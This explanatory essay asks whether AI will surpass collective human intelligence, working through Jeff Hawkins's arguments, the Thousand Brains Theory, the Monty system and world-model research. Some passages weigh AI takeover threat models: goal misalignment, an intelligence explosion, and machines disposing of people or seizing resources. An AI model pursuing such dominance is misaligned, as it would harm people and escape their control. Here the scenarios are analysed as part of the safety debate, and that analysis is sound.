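# Whether AI will outpace collective human intelligence in real-world tasks, and the role of world models

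## The question and Hawkins's argument

Collective human intelligence is what people can do together, through specialisation, institutions, tools and shared knowledge. No single person knows all of medicine or could make a phone from raw materials, but people working together run hospitals and manufacture phones. Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will outdo this combined ability in real-world work, as it has already outdone the best human players of chess and Go. Part of the disagreement is about what intelligence is. Many researchers tie it to a world model, an internal representation that lets a brain or machine predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. If they are right, the answer depends largely on how fast a machine can acquire such a model and how much of the world the model can cover.

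Jeff Hawkins, an American engineer turned neuroscientist, has used this view of intelligence to argue that machines will not surpass what people can do collectively. According to the Computer History Museum's profile *Jeff Hawkins*, he founded Palm Computing in 1992 and created the PalmPilot, then co-founded Handspring, whose Treo was a forerunner of the modern smartphone. In 2002 he returned to an early interest in the brain and founded a centre for theoretical neuroscience, now at the University of California, Berkeley. Three years later he co-founded Numenta to work out how the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, functions. He calls the neocortex the organ of intelligence. As of 2025 he led the Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit effort at Numenta to build AI on his theory. He still regards the arrival of intelligent machines as inevitable.

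Hawkins makes the argument in chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains* (2021), where he answers two fears about AI. One is goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues aims that harm people and nobody can stop it. The other is the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI and progress reinforces itself. That idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Such work includes designing machines, Good reasoned, so the machine could design even better ones. In the version Hawkins retells, each generation arrives sooner than the last, until people can no longer understand what the machines are doing. The machines then get rid of people or keep them because they are useful.

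Hawkins thinks people who tell this story have misunderstood intelligence. But Good, like Hawkins, expected that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought.

### Five premises

Hawkins did not number the steps of his argument, but chapter 11 contains five.

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world. Designers can give a machine the capacity to learn, but the machine must still acquire the knowledge, and that takes time. A stove has a knob that turns up the heat, and Hawkins sees no equivalent knob to "up the knowledge" of a machine.

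2. Most learning requires physical interaction with the world. Astronomers learned about planets around other stars by building a new type of telescope and collecting data for years, and no brain, however fast, could have skipped that stage. A machine that runs a million times faster than a brain therefore cannot acquire knowledge a million times faster.

3. What people can do collectively is too varied for any machine to surpass them in every field. Such a machine would have to fly every type of aeroplane, write software in every programming language and know the history of every culture, and the list would go on from there.

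4. The world keeps changing, and so does what people know about it. If scientists make a discovery by experiment, they alone have the knowledge at first, and no machine could have reached it by thought. Nobody, human or machine, can hold a permanent advantage under such conditions.

5. AI has had most of its successes on static tasks, whose rules and correct answers do not change. Go has fixed rules, a calculator performs fixed operations, and engineers train and test image classifiers on a fixed set of labels. A machine can stay ahead at a static task indefinitely, but Hawkins holds that most real tasks are changing tasks, whose correct performance shifts over time so that old skill loses value.

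Hawkins uses these premises to make two separate arguments in the chapter. The first is that machines must learn what they know, mostly at the pace of the physical world, so there can be no explosion in which they "suddenly know much more than we do". The second is that "superhuman intelligence", which he takes to mean machines that surpass people in every way and on every task, is impossible because human ability is broad and the world constantly changes. Since these arguments rule out only a sudden lead and superiority at everything, someone could accept both and still expect machines to pull ahead gradually in most fields.

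The observation about static tasks was a comment on AI's record as of 2021. It is a reason not to read too much into a victory at Go, but it is not proof that machines must fail at changing tasks.

Hawkins also explains collective intelligence in terms of learned models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), he said that people with more sophisticated models are smarter, but that two people can be very smart about different things because they have had different experiences. People share their models by telling each other what they have learned, and together they can do what none of them could do alone. Hawkins described this as magnifying individual intelligence, and placed the core of intelligence in the single brain.

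### Language models, agents and benchmarks

When Hawkins wrote the book, he could describe AI systems as specialists. Chapter 8 gives the example of a program that plays Go better than any human and can do nothing else. The same chapter discusses an early language model, the kind of system that now dominates the field. A language model is a large artificial neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable values that developers tune on examples. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. They usually then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

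Hawkins reported that AI scientists disagreed over whether these networks had true knowledge or merely imitated people by remembering statistics. He thought they lacked knowledge, and he still thought so after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. When Sima asked him about ChatGPT in *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, Hawkins replied that chatbots know only the statistics of text and will stay limited as long as they cannot move and interact with the world.

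Hawkins's 2021 complaint that AI systems lack versatility no longer fits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers "general-purpose AI", its term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A single such system can write a program, translate a contract and explain a proof. Hawkins also complained in chapter 8 that AI systems stop learning once their developers put them to use, and versatility alone does not solve that problem.

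An AI agent is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, today usually built around a language model. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a program opens files, runs the code, reads the error message, tries a change and runs the code again, without a person directing each step. Agents matter for Hawkins's argument because he does not require a physical body. In chapter 10 he requires only that a system can act to change what its sensors receive, and he gives a bot exploring the internet as an example. An agent with a web browser meets this requirement and a chatbot without tools does not, though the agent would still need to learn a lasting model from what it finds.

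A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers keep the tasks the same so that they can compare this year's system with last year's, which makes most benchmarks static tasks in Hawkins's sense. Some real work is also static, such as adding up a company's accounts, but much of it changes. For example, legislatures rewrite tax law, so tax advice that was good three years ago may now be wrong. A high benchmark score is evidence of skill at the tasks in the benchmark, but researchers need separate evidence to show how far that skill carries over to changing work.

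### What Hawkins grants to machines

Hawkins nevertheless looks forward, in chapter 10, to a time when machines "can think faster and deeper than us" and can sense things that people cannot. He notes that a neuron needs at least five milliseconds to do anything useful, while silicon transistors operate almost a million times faster. An artificial neocortex could also be far larger than a natural one. Hawkins says a human brain has about 150,000 cortical columns (small, repeated units of the neocortex), sees no obvious limit on the number in a machine, and considers a machine with 150 million.

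Hawkins suggests that extra size alone may bring only modest gains. Some people have a primary visual region twice as large as other people's, which gives them sharper sight but no superpower. Adding more regions with more complex connections might do more. Human brains differ from monkey brains in roughly this way, and Hawkins infers that machines could surpass people in depth of understanding. He adds that people might still be able to follow the machines' discoveries, just as he can understand Einstein's even though he couldn't have made them.

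Hawkins also allows exceptions to the physical limit on learning. Mathematicians mostly think, write and share ideas, so machines could in principle work on some mathematical problems a million times faster. Machines could be considerably faster even where the limit applies. In his example of robots building a habitat on Mars, a robot takes as long as a person to drill a hole, but robots make fewer mistakes and do not tire, so the whole project might go several times faster. That would still be a large advantage if it lasted for years, and the five premises do not rule it out.

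### Three conclusions of different strength

Hawkins's argument might support three conclusions that are easy to confuse. The single-machine claim is that no machine beats every human at everything. The collective claim is that no population of machines, however large and cooperative, beats humanity working together. The safety claim is that AI cannot gain a decisive or dangerous advantage over people. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each premise supports each claim.

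| Premise | Single-machine claim | Collective claim | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines have to learn what they know | Some | Little | Some |
| Most learning needs physical interaction | Some | Some | Some |
| Human abilities are too varied | Strong | Little | Little |
| The world keeps changing | Strong | Some | Little |
| AI's successes have been on static tasks | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |

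The entries in the last row are all "indirect" because that premise only weakens evidence for the other side.

Hawkins argues most directly for the single-machine claim, which is the easiest to defend because one exception anywhere makes it true, such as a laboratory with an unpublished result. This also makes the claim modest, since it would hold even if machines outperformed people at nearly all paid work. It does little to weaken Good's reasoning, which depends only on skill at designing machines, and a system could have that skill and still fly aeroplanes badly.

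Hawkins's argument is not enough to support the collective claim. He says no human knows everything because "no one person can be everywhere and do everything", and that the same holds for machines. But people overcame that limit by dividing the work, and he gives no reason why machines could not do the same. In Chapter 10 he even describes some of the means, such as training one construction robot, perhaps for years, and then copying what it has learned into a dozen others. He also imagines a single machine with sensors spread across the Earth or the solar system, which would come fairly close to being everywhere. Physical limits on learning give the collective claim some support, but they slow human scientists too, so they do not by themselves keep people ahead. Hawkins says that some humans will always be more expert than machines at some things unless machines have replaced all the scientists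 and other human experts, and whether machines could do that is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

The five premises can establish at most that an AI advantage would not be sudden, total or permanent. That does not settle the safety claim, because a temporary lead in a few important fields might be dangerous enough. Hawkins bases his confidence about safety mainly on other grounds, as he shows when he answers the common objection that indigenous peoples also felt secure until foreigners arrived with superior technology. He sees some truth in the objection and concedes that some machines "will be smarter, faster, and more capable than humans". But he replies that the invaders acted out of greed and a desire for dominance, and that machines will have no such drives unless people build them in. Elsewhere in the chapter he adds that no machine can take control of the world's resources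 unless people let it.

He also points out that introduced diseases killed more indigenous people than the invaders did directly, which supports his view that intelligence was not the main cause of death. But it also weakens any argument that the five premises imply safety, because a virus can devastate a population despite being worse than people at almost everything.

Hawkins's own claim about safety is narrower than the one in the table. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called AI a dangerous technology that people could apply badly, and said he disagreed with others only about whether AI systems would create an existential risk on their own.

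## How the brain models the world, according to Hawkins

Hawkins came to his view of intelligence through neuroscience, and he and his colleagues at Numenta have developed it into the Thousand Brains Theory, a proposal about what the neocortex does. According to the theory, a person has thousands of models of a coffee cup rather than one. Thousands of cortical columns each learn their own model through movement, and they pool their evidence to recognise the cup.

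### One circuit, many copies

Hawkins's theory builds on an idea from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The neocortex is a sheet of cells about as large as a dinner napkin and two or three millimetres thick. Some of its regions handle sight and others touch or language, yet their circuitry looks much the same under a microscope. Mountcastle suggested that all regions run the same basic procedure and differ mainly in the signals they receive. On this view, the human neocortex grew large because evolution kept adding copies of one unit, the cortical column.

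In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, Hawkins compared a column to a little grain of rice and said it contains roughly 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. Each column gets its input from one small patch of a sense organ, such as part of a fingertip or a spot on the retina. Researchers do not agree on how big a column is. Hawkins's count of 150,000 columns assumes that each covers about one square millimetre, while *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) gives a diameter of 300 to 600 micrometres, which would imply several times as many.

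Mountcastle's idea leaves open what the shared procedure is, and the Thousand Brains Theory is an attempt to answer that question.

### Why a column must know where its sensor is

Hawkins's main clue was that the brain predicts what it will sense. When people pick up a familiar cup, they expect a certain feeling at each fingertip. They rarely notice this expectation unless it is wrong, for instance because the rim is chipped. Their surprise at the chip is evidence that the brain had predicted a smooth rim.

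To predict what a finger will feel when it moves, the brain has to know where the finger is. A finger resting on the wall of the cup just below the rim will meet an edge if it moves up a centimetre, but a finger halfway down will meet only more wall, even though the current sensation and the movement are the same in both cases. The brain has to know the finger's location relative to the cup, because the cup may be upright on a table one day and upside down on a rack the next.

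Hawkins concluded that each column must have a reference frame, a system of locations like the grid on a map, and that it attaches what it knows about an object to those locations. A column learns a cup by storing features such as the smooth wall, the rim and the handle at their locations on the cup.

Neuroscientists had already found cells that do something similar for the whole body. Grid cells, in a part of the brain called the entorhinal cortex, help an animal keep track of where it is in a room. Each grid cell fires at many regularly spaced places, so it takes a combination of cells to identify the animal's position. In a simplified one-dimensional example, three rings have 3, 4 and 5 cells, with one cell active in each ring. Every step to the right moves the activity one cell forward in all three rings, and every step to the left moves it one cell back. The combination repeats only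 after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, so 12 cells distinguish 60 positions. Adding a fourth ring of 7 cells raises the number to 420. The animal can update this code from its own movement without seeing anything, which neuroscientists call path integration.

Hawkins reasoned that such complicated machinery was unlikely to have evolved twice. He therefore proposed that every column contains its own cells, similar to grid cells, that track where the column's patch of skin or retina is on the object it is sensing.

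### Recognising a cup with one finger, then with five

Suppose a blindfolded person touches an object with one fingertip and feels a smooth, curved wall. The object could be a cup, a bowl or a soup can, and the finger could be at many places on it. The column connected to the fingertip keeps all these possibilities open.

When the finger moves up, the column shifts the finger's supposed location by the same movement for each possibility and predicts what the finger will feel there. The finger feels a thin rim with empty space behind it, which rules out the unopened can. It then moves along the wall and bumps into a handle, which rules out the bowl. Only the cup remains, and the column has also determined where the finger is on it. The column identifies the cup from the arrangement of the three sensations, because none of them is enough by itself.

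Hawkins and colleagues assign these jobs to different layers of the column. Cells in a deep layer (6a) represent the sensor's location on the object, and cells in a middle layer (4) represent the feature at that location. Activity in both layers changes with every movement. Cells in an upper layer (3) represent the object itself, and their activity stays the same while the finger remains on the cup.

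With five fingers, the person may not need to explore the cup. The thumb rests on the wall, the index finger on the rim and the middle finger inside the handle. Each of the three columns could not identify the cup by itself, but connections between columns let them share their candidates, and only the cup is consistent with all three inputs. Hawkins calls this voting. It also works between senses, since columns that receive input from the eyes have their own models of the cup. Hawkins thinks voting explains why a person experiences one cup and not thousands of fragments, even though no column receives input from the whole cup.

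Hawkins also uses voting to explain how people recognise an image that flashes up too briefly for their eyes to move. On The Jim Rutt Show, he recalled that vision researchers used to tell him that this showed movement could not be essential. He replies that people need movement to learn the models, but once they have them, many columns can each take a piece of the image and vote.

*The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) classifies cortical columns as a form of collective intelligence for this reason. There the term refers to many simple units inside one brain, a narrower sense than in the debate about AI and humanity.

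### Cups with logos, and thoughts without objects

Most objects are made up of other objects, and a theory of world models has to account for this. In the Thousand Brains Theory, columns at every level of the neocortex learn complete objects. This differs from the usual account of vision, in which early regions detect edges, later ones combine the edges into shapes, and only the last ones represent complete objects. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the connections between levels link one object to another, such as a logo to the cup it is on.

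They argue that the brain makes this link location by location. Storing only the logo's position, angle and size on the cup would not be enough, because a logo can bend in the middle or grow larger towards one end, and people still learn the result in a few glances. If a column in the higher region represents the cup and a column below it represents the logo, each glance can link one point on the cup to one point on the logo, without the brain having to relearn either object.

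The same paper gives a new role to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays nearly all sensory signals to the neocortex. A cup on its side sends different signals to the eye from an upright one. Hawkins and his co-authors propose that cells in the thalamus rotate the incoming signals to match the orientation of the stored model. As support, they cite recordings from monkeys in a tilting chair, where some neurons in the first visual region responded to an edge the same way however the animal was tilted. But the mechanism requires a cell to switch between several strong inputs and pass on only one, which they concede "is not how neurons normally behave". They list it among their unconfirmed predictions.

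The theory is most ambitious and least complete on abstract thought. Hawkins holds that the neocortex stores all knowledge in reference frames and that thinking is movement through them. For example, a person can arrange historical events by place or date and then move from one to the next. Hawkins suggests that in mathematics, concepts are like locations and operations are like movements. Someone who often applies a particular transform to equations knows what result to expect, just as someone moving a finger up a cup expects to feel the rim. Viviane Clay, who leads the work to turn the theory into software, extends the idea to language. She says that syntax concerns the positions of words relative to each other, and that words get their meaning from links to models that people have learned through their senses.

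Hawkins said on The Jim Rutt Show that he has only parts of the answer for abstract thought. He is confident mainly because the brain regions that handle it look almost the same as those that handle sight and touch, so he infers that they work in the same way. This inference from anatomy is no stronger than Mountcastle's idea, on which it rests. It matters a great deal because much of what people do collectively, such as law, finance and most of science, is abstract.

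### Evidence for and against

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins cites evolution and flexibility, as well as microscopic anatomy, as evidence that the neocortex repeats a common circuit. The human neocortex expanded over a few million years, which was probably too short for evolution to devise many new abilities one by one, but long enough to copy a unit that already worked. The neocortex is also flexible. In blind people, regions that normally handle sight take on touch or hearing, and people can write computer programs and make ice cream, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either.

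These facts fit well with a general-purpose learning procedure in the neocortex. They are much weaker evidence that the procedure uses reference frames, since they would fit almost any flexible way of learning. Cells in the neocortex that track locations on objects would be more direct evidence. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins said that researchers have found equivalents of grid cells and place cells (which fire when an animal is at a particular spot) everywhere in the cortex they have looked. But in the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors still treat grid cells in layer 6 as a prediction. Even grid-like activity in a region would not be enough, because the theory needs each column to have a separate location signal for its own patch of skin or retina.

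Regions also differ from one another. The first visual region in monkeys and humans has extra layers that dogs, cats and rats lack, and some other regions contain a type of cell not found elsewhere. Hawkins replies that the extra layers cannot be essential to sight, because animals without them can see, and that scientists should work out the common design before the adjustments. This is a sensible way to do research, but he accepts that the extra layers may be essential for some things people do. If small adjustments account for abilities such as language, a machine that copied only the common design might lack those abilities.

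Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex, which he calls the "new brain", and everything else, which he calls the "old brain". Neuroscientists are likely to object to this division more than to any other part of his account. The new brain learns the model of the world, and the old brain supplies needs and emotions. In his example, the old brain signals hunger and the neocortex comes up with two routes to food. One route crosses a field where tigers live, and the old brain vetoes it because it associates tigers with danger. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place without wanting to go there. This comparison underlies his view that an intelligent machine would have no drives unless people built them in.

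One problem with the division is that the neocortex is not so new. Birds and reptiles, including the crocodiles that Hawkins cites as animals without a proper neocortex, have a related structure called the pallium. Neurons in the bird pallium are arranged differently in space, but there is some evidence that they form similar circuits. A comparison by the researcher Tegan McCaslin found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with the same number of neurons in the pallium and neocortex, respectively.

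A second problem is that the neocortex does not work alone. It constantly exchanges signals with the thalamus, the basal ganglia (which help select actions and, some researchers think, thoughts) and the cerebellum (which helps make movements smooth). The human thalamus and cerebellum are also far larger than a chimpanzee's. Hawkins's own theory now relies on the thalamus to rotate every incoming signal, which makes it harder to call the neocortex alone the organ of intelligence.

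Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agrees with much of Hawkins's framework, thinks these objections are correct but that Hawkins could answer them by dividing the brain differently. Byrnes divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem contains no useful knowledge at birth and becomes more helpful as it learns. It includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and sends signals that reward some thoughts and plans and discourage others. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of the learning subsystem, so Byrnes's division is compatible with birds being intelligent.

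This version keeps the idea of a general learning procedure but no longer separates the world model from motivation. Byrnes says that when a person thinks "I really want to get out of debt", the neocortex stores the meaning of the thought and the basal ganglia store the wanting, and both regions belong to the learning subsystem. He also doubts that a learner without rewards would be very capable, because people use rewards to decide which line of thought to pursue and when to give up on it. This is one reason he takes the dangers of brain-like AI more seriously than Hawkins does.

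### Monty, a program built on the theory

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty, the first working program based on the theory, named after Mountcastle. Having a program makes the theory easier to assess. Monty copies the proposed division of labour in the brain but does not simulate neurons. Sensor modules report what a small patch senses and where, learning modules act as columns, and a motor system moves the sensors. They all exchange messages in one common format, so in principle a developer can connect a camera, a touch sensor or an ultrasound probe to the same kind of learning module.

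A learning module stores an object as a set of points. Each point has a location in the object's reference frame, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour and curvature. When Monty has to recognise something, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses, each combining an object, a rotation *R*, a location *x* on the object and an evidence score. One hypothesis might be that the object is the cup, lying on its side, with the sensor on its rim.

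Monty builds the list from its first observation. For each stored point, it calculates which rotation of the object would align the stored surface with the surface it just sensed, so the list can include rotations that were not in its training. It then repeats a short cycle.

1. The sensor moves by a certain distance in a certain direction, *v*.
2. For each hypothesis, Monty converts the movement into the object's own frame and updates the location: *x*(new) = *x*(old) + *R*⁻¹*v*.
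3. Monty compares the new observation with the points stored near that location. If the surface orientation matches, the evidence for the hypothesis goes up, and if it does not, the evidence goes down. A matching colour can add evidence, but a different colour never takes any away, so a familiar cup in an unfamiliar colour remains a candidate.
4. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. If that has not happened after a maximum number of steps, it gives the leading hypothesis as its answer.

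Monty can also choose where to look. If the two best candidates are a mug and a soup can, it lines up its two stored models, finds the point on the mug that is farthest from anything on the can, usually on the handle, and moves the sensor there.

Voting closely follows the five fingers example. Suppose one module's best hypothesis places its sensor on the rim of the cup, and a second sensor is four centimetres away. The first module calculates where on the cup the second sensor should be and sends that location as a vote. The second module raises the evidence only for those of its own hypotheses that are close to that location. Two modules that both detect something cup-like therefore support each other only if their locations are consistent.

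### What Monty can do

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first quantitative tests of Monty. The tests used simulated versions of 77 household objects from a standard robotics collection. During training, Monty viewed each object from 14 angles, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube, through a narrow patch of 64 by 64 pixels that also recorded depth. The researchers gave Monty each object's identity and orientation during training, but it had to infer both in the tests.

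| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Angles from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Angles from training, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles, with sensor noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New angles, with sensor noise and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would have been right 1.3% of the time. The last row is the most informative, because many of the objects are hard to tell apart without their colours, even for people. Monty still identified nearly three quarters of the objects, which suggests it relies mainly on shape, as it should according to the theory.

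The tests also confirmed the prediction about several fingers. As the researchers added learning modules, Monty needed far fewer steps to reach a confident answer, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Choosing informative movements helped less. In a version of Monty that already followed the contours of objects, it raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

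Leadholm and colleagues then compared Monty with vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition neural network. After a single view of each object, Monty was correct about half the time, compared with about 30% for a transformer without earlier training. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. Only a transformer already trained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming objects, and it was still worse at judging their orientation.

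Another experiment tested continual learning, which means learning from experience during use and retaining what was learned, without separate retraining. The researchers taught each system the 77 objects one at a time, without showing it the earlier ones again. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as the number of objects grew. The transformer largely forgot the old objects as it learned new ones, a common weakness of neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. Monty avoids this because a new observation changes only one point in the model of one object, whereas training a transformer adjusts connections that the old knowledge also depends on. Monty adds storage for every new object, but after all 77 it held about 4 million values, compared with 86 million in the transformer.

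The researchers estimate that training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty.

That ratio needs careful interpretation, because nearly all of the transformer's computation went into its earlier training on a collection with more than 21,000 categories, while Monty has learned 77 objects. Monty's designers also built in the geometry of three-dimensional space, so it did not have to learn from examples how objects look when rotated. The computation Monty needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned, which the researchers hope to reduce by merging models that share parts. They do not claim that Monty is better than all other learning systems, and their results are best read as evidence that reference frames make learning very efficient when the task is to recognise solid shapes.

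Recognising solid shapes is also a small part of modelling a world. In these tests, every object stood alone and still in a simulator, and Monty did not have to use any of them for a task. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested their proposals about compound objects, such as the cup with a logo, in a computational model.

In *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, Goria (2026), an outside researcher, added the laws of motion for rigid bodies to Monty's hypotheses, so that the way an object flies through the air counts as evidence about what it is. Goria tested this in simulation on four boxes that were identical on the outside but had a weight hidden in different places. Ordinary Monty was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing, while the extended version was right 79% of the time after three throws. A separate physics program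 that consulted Monty's hypotheses again after every throw did about as well, at 84%, so the gain came from using the motion and did not require building the physics into Monty. Goria also noted in November 2026 that the project had proposed a way to model how objects behave, such as a stapler opening and closing, but that as far as Goria knew nobody had implemented it.

### The project in 2026

Numenta announced in January 2025 that it was turning the Thousand Brains Project into an independent non-profit with Clay as executive director. Clay writes in the project's *2025 Review / 2026 Direction & Goals* (2026) that Monty moved a sensor in the real world for the first time in 2025. In December 2025, Hawkins set out three goals for 2026 in the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025): a larger community, a platform that other developers can use, and new capabilities.

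The Thousand Brains Project's latest progress report, *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026), covers the first three months of 2026. The team had built a working prototype that connects Monty to MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics, improved Monty's modelling of compound objects, and prepared code for an ultrasound application. Monty is still a research system, and it does not write software, hold a conversation or control a robot that does useful work. The AI systems that do these things in 2026 use deep neural networks, which Hawkins considers a different and lesser kind of technology.

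### What the theory implies for machines

If the Thousand Brains Theory is right, a human world model consists of a very large number of overlapping models, each of which stores features at locations and uses movement to predict what comes next. The theory would also explain why Hawkins cares so much about embodiment, which means having sensors that the system can move in physical or virtual space. Without movement, a cortical column could not connect one sensation to another.

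But evidence that the brain works this way does not rule out other designs, because Hawkins's theory does not prove that good prediction requires explicit reference frames. Birds evolved considerable intelligence with a pallium that lacks the layered columns found in mammals. A neural network might develop something equivalent to a reference frame during training, or might predict well by some other method, and researchers can find out only by examining the network. Clay and colleagues also describe their approach as complementary to deep learning, and would leave some tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure from its genetic sequence, to deep-learning systems.

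The theory gives even less support to the idea that machines must learn slowly. In the theory, learning requires movement, but not necessarily at a human pace, and in a simulator a sensor can move as fast as the computer can calculate. Voting lets a system with more sensors recognise things in fewer movements, and Monty could recognise about half of its objects after seeing each one once. If engineers succeed in building machines on Hawkins's principles, those machines might therefore learn faster than today's AI systems. Any firm limit on how quickly a machine can learn has to come from the pace of the physical world.

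## What world models are in AI, and which systems have them

Monty is one of many attempts to give a machine a world model, and most of the others are not based on cortical columns. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Researchers had applied the idea to neural networks by the early 1990s, and David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the term with their 2018 paper *World Models*. One of their programs learned to predict what would happen next in a video game, practised playing inside its own predictions, and then used the skill in the real game.

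### Predicting the next state

The technical definition of a world model starts from a loop in which an agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation. The state is a complete description of the situation, including the position and speed of every object. The observation is only what reaches the agent's sensors, such as the pixels of a camera image.

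A world model predicts how an action will change the state. In its simplest form, it is a function *f* that takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and gives the predicted next state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). Because many actions have uncertain results, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The model needs only the properties that matter for its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, so a chess program can ignore what the pieces are made of.

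Suppose a delivery robot at the foot of a slippery ramp has to reach a platform. It can try the ramp or go round to an unreliable lift. Its world model has three lines.

| State | Action | Predicted next state |
|---|---|---|
| Foot of the ramp | Climb | Platform 60%, foot of the ramp 40% |
| Foot of the ramp | Go round | Lift 100% |
| Lift | Press the button | Platform 80%, lift 20% |

If the robot has time for two moves, it can try the ramp twice, for a success rate of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. Going round leaves time for one try at the lift, which works 80% of the time, so the ramp is better. With three moves, the ramp gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 93.6%, but going round now allows two tries at the lift and gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. The robot should switch to the lift, and it can work this out without further practice. Engineers would call a robot model-free if it had learned only the habit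 of climbing whenever it reached the ramp. Such a robot would have to learn a new habit by trial and error.

Real environments have too many states to list in a table. A planner therefore tries many sequences of actions inside the model, picks the one that ends closest to the goal, carries out the first few actions, then observes the result and plans again. Small errors accumulate in long plans. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a whole 100-step sequence right only 37% of the time.

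### Renderers, simulators and planners

Companies now use the term "world model" for very different products. In the World Labs essay, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team sort these products by their output. A renderer produces images for people to look at. A simulator produces the state of the world, with shapes and physics that another program can use in calculations. A planner takes an observation and a goal and produces actions. For a cup on a table, a renderer would show it from a new angle, a simulator would calculate what happens when something pushes it, and a planner would find the hand movements to pick it up. Li expects the three to merge eventually, because they all depend on the same knowledge of how the cup behaves.

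This classification is broader than the formal definition. A video generator that turns a text prompt into a film clip is a renderer, but it does not predict the results of actions. A planner can turn observations directly into actions without an explicit model, as the robot with the ramp habit does.

Li considers simulators the most important kind and the one that gets the least attention. Her company, World Labs, builds them, so it has an interest in this view. Its Marble system generates three-dimensional scenes with solid surfaces that a physics program can use, and its *Research & Insights* page lists the release of a successor, Atlas, in November 2026. But the essay's warning about renderers is well founded. A generated city can look flawless from a drone and still fail when someone tries to drive through it, because a renderer produces what a viewer would see and has no explicit three-dimensional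 structure behind the images.

Google DeepMind's Genie systems are the best-known interactive renderers. In December 2024, the company introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a three-dimensional world that a person or an AI agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse (Google DeepMind, 2024). It was built to provide unlimited training environments for agents. Because Genie 2 predicts how the scene will change after each key press, it also meets the formal definition of a world model, at least for what appears on the screen.

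Genie 4 followed in October 2026 as a research preview with restricted access. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it is Google's first real-time world model to generate sound. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that Genie 4 can imitate collisions and the way a maple seed spins as it falls, and that users can change the scene by typing while they explore it. It keeps a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the trial version of Genie 3.

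Google has also combined the image generator with its Gemini language models, one of which plans events while the simulation runs. Image generators have had trouble keeping causes and effects in order. For example, a stove fire in a generated kitchen should produce smoke and then set off the sprinklers. The design suggests that Google found a language model useful for predicting what usually happens next, which counts slightly against the view that such models contain no knowledge of the world beyond the statistics of text.

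Two minutes is still very short. A person's model of their own kitchen lasts for years and includes what is in the cupboards.

### Prediction without pixels

Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his startup, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence). His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a list of numbers that summarises a scene instead of predicting its pixels. Predicting the pixels would require predicting how every leaf of a tree moves in the wind, which is impossible and rarely useful.

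1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current camera image into a summary, *z*.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes *z* and a proposed action and predicts the summary of the next image. The program repeats this step to look further ahead.
3. To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal as *g* and searches for actions that make the distance between the final predicted summary and *g* as small as possible.

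Training adjusts both networks so that the predicted summaries match the real ones. If the networks gave every image the same summary, every prediction would be correct but useless. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding a penalty that forces the summaries to spread out.

The main practical advantage is speed. V-JEPA 2 is an earlier system that learned from video, and its developers trained a version to predict the effects of actions. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), that version needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable planner that generates pixels needs about four minutes. Sixteen seconds is fast enough for stacking blocks, but it is still too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling glass.

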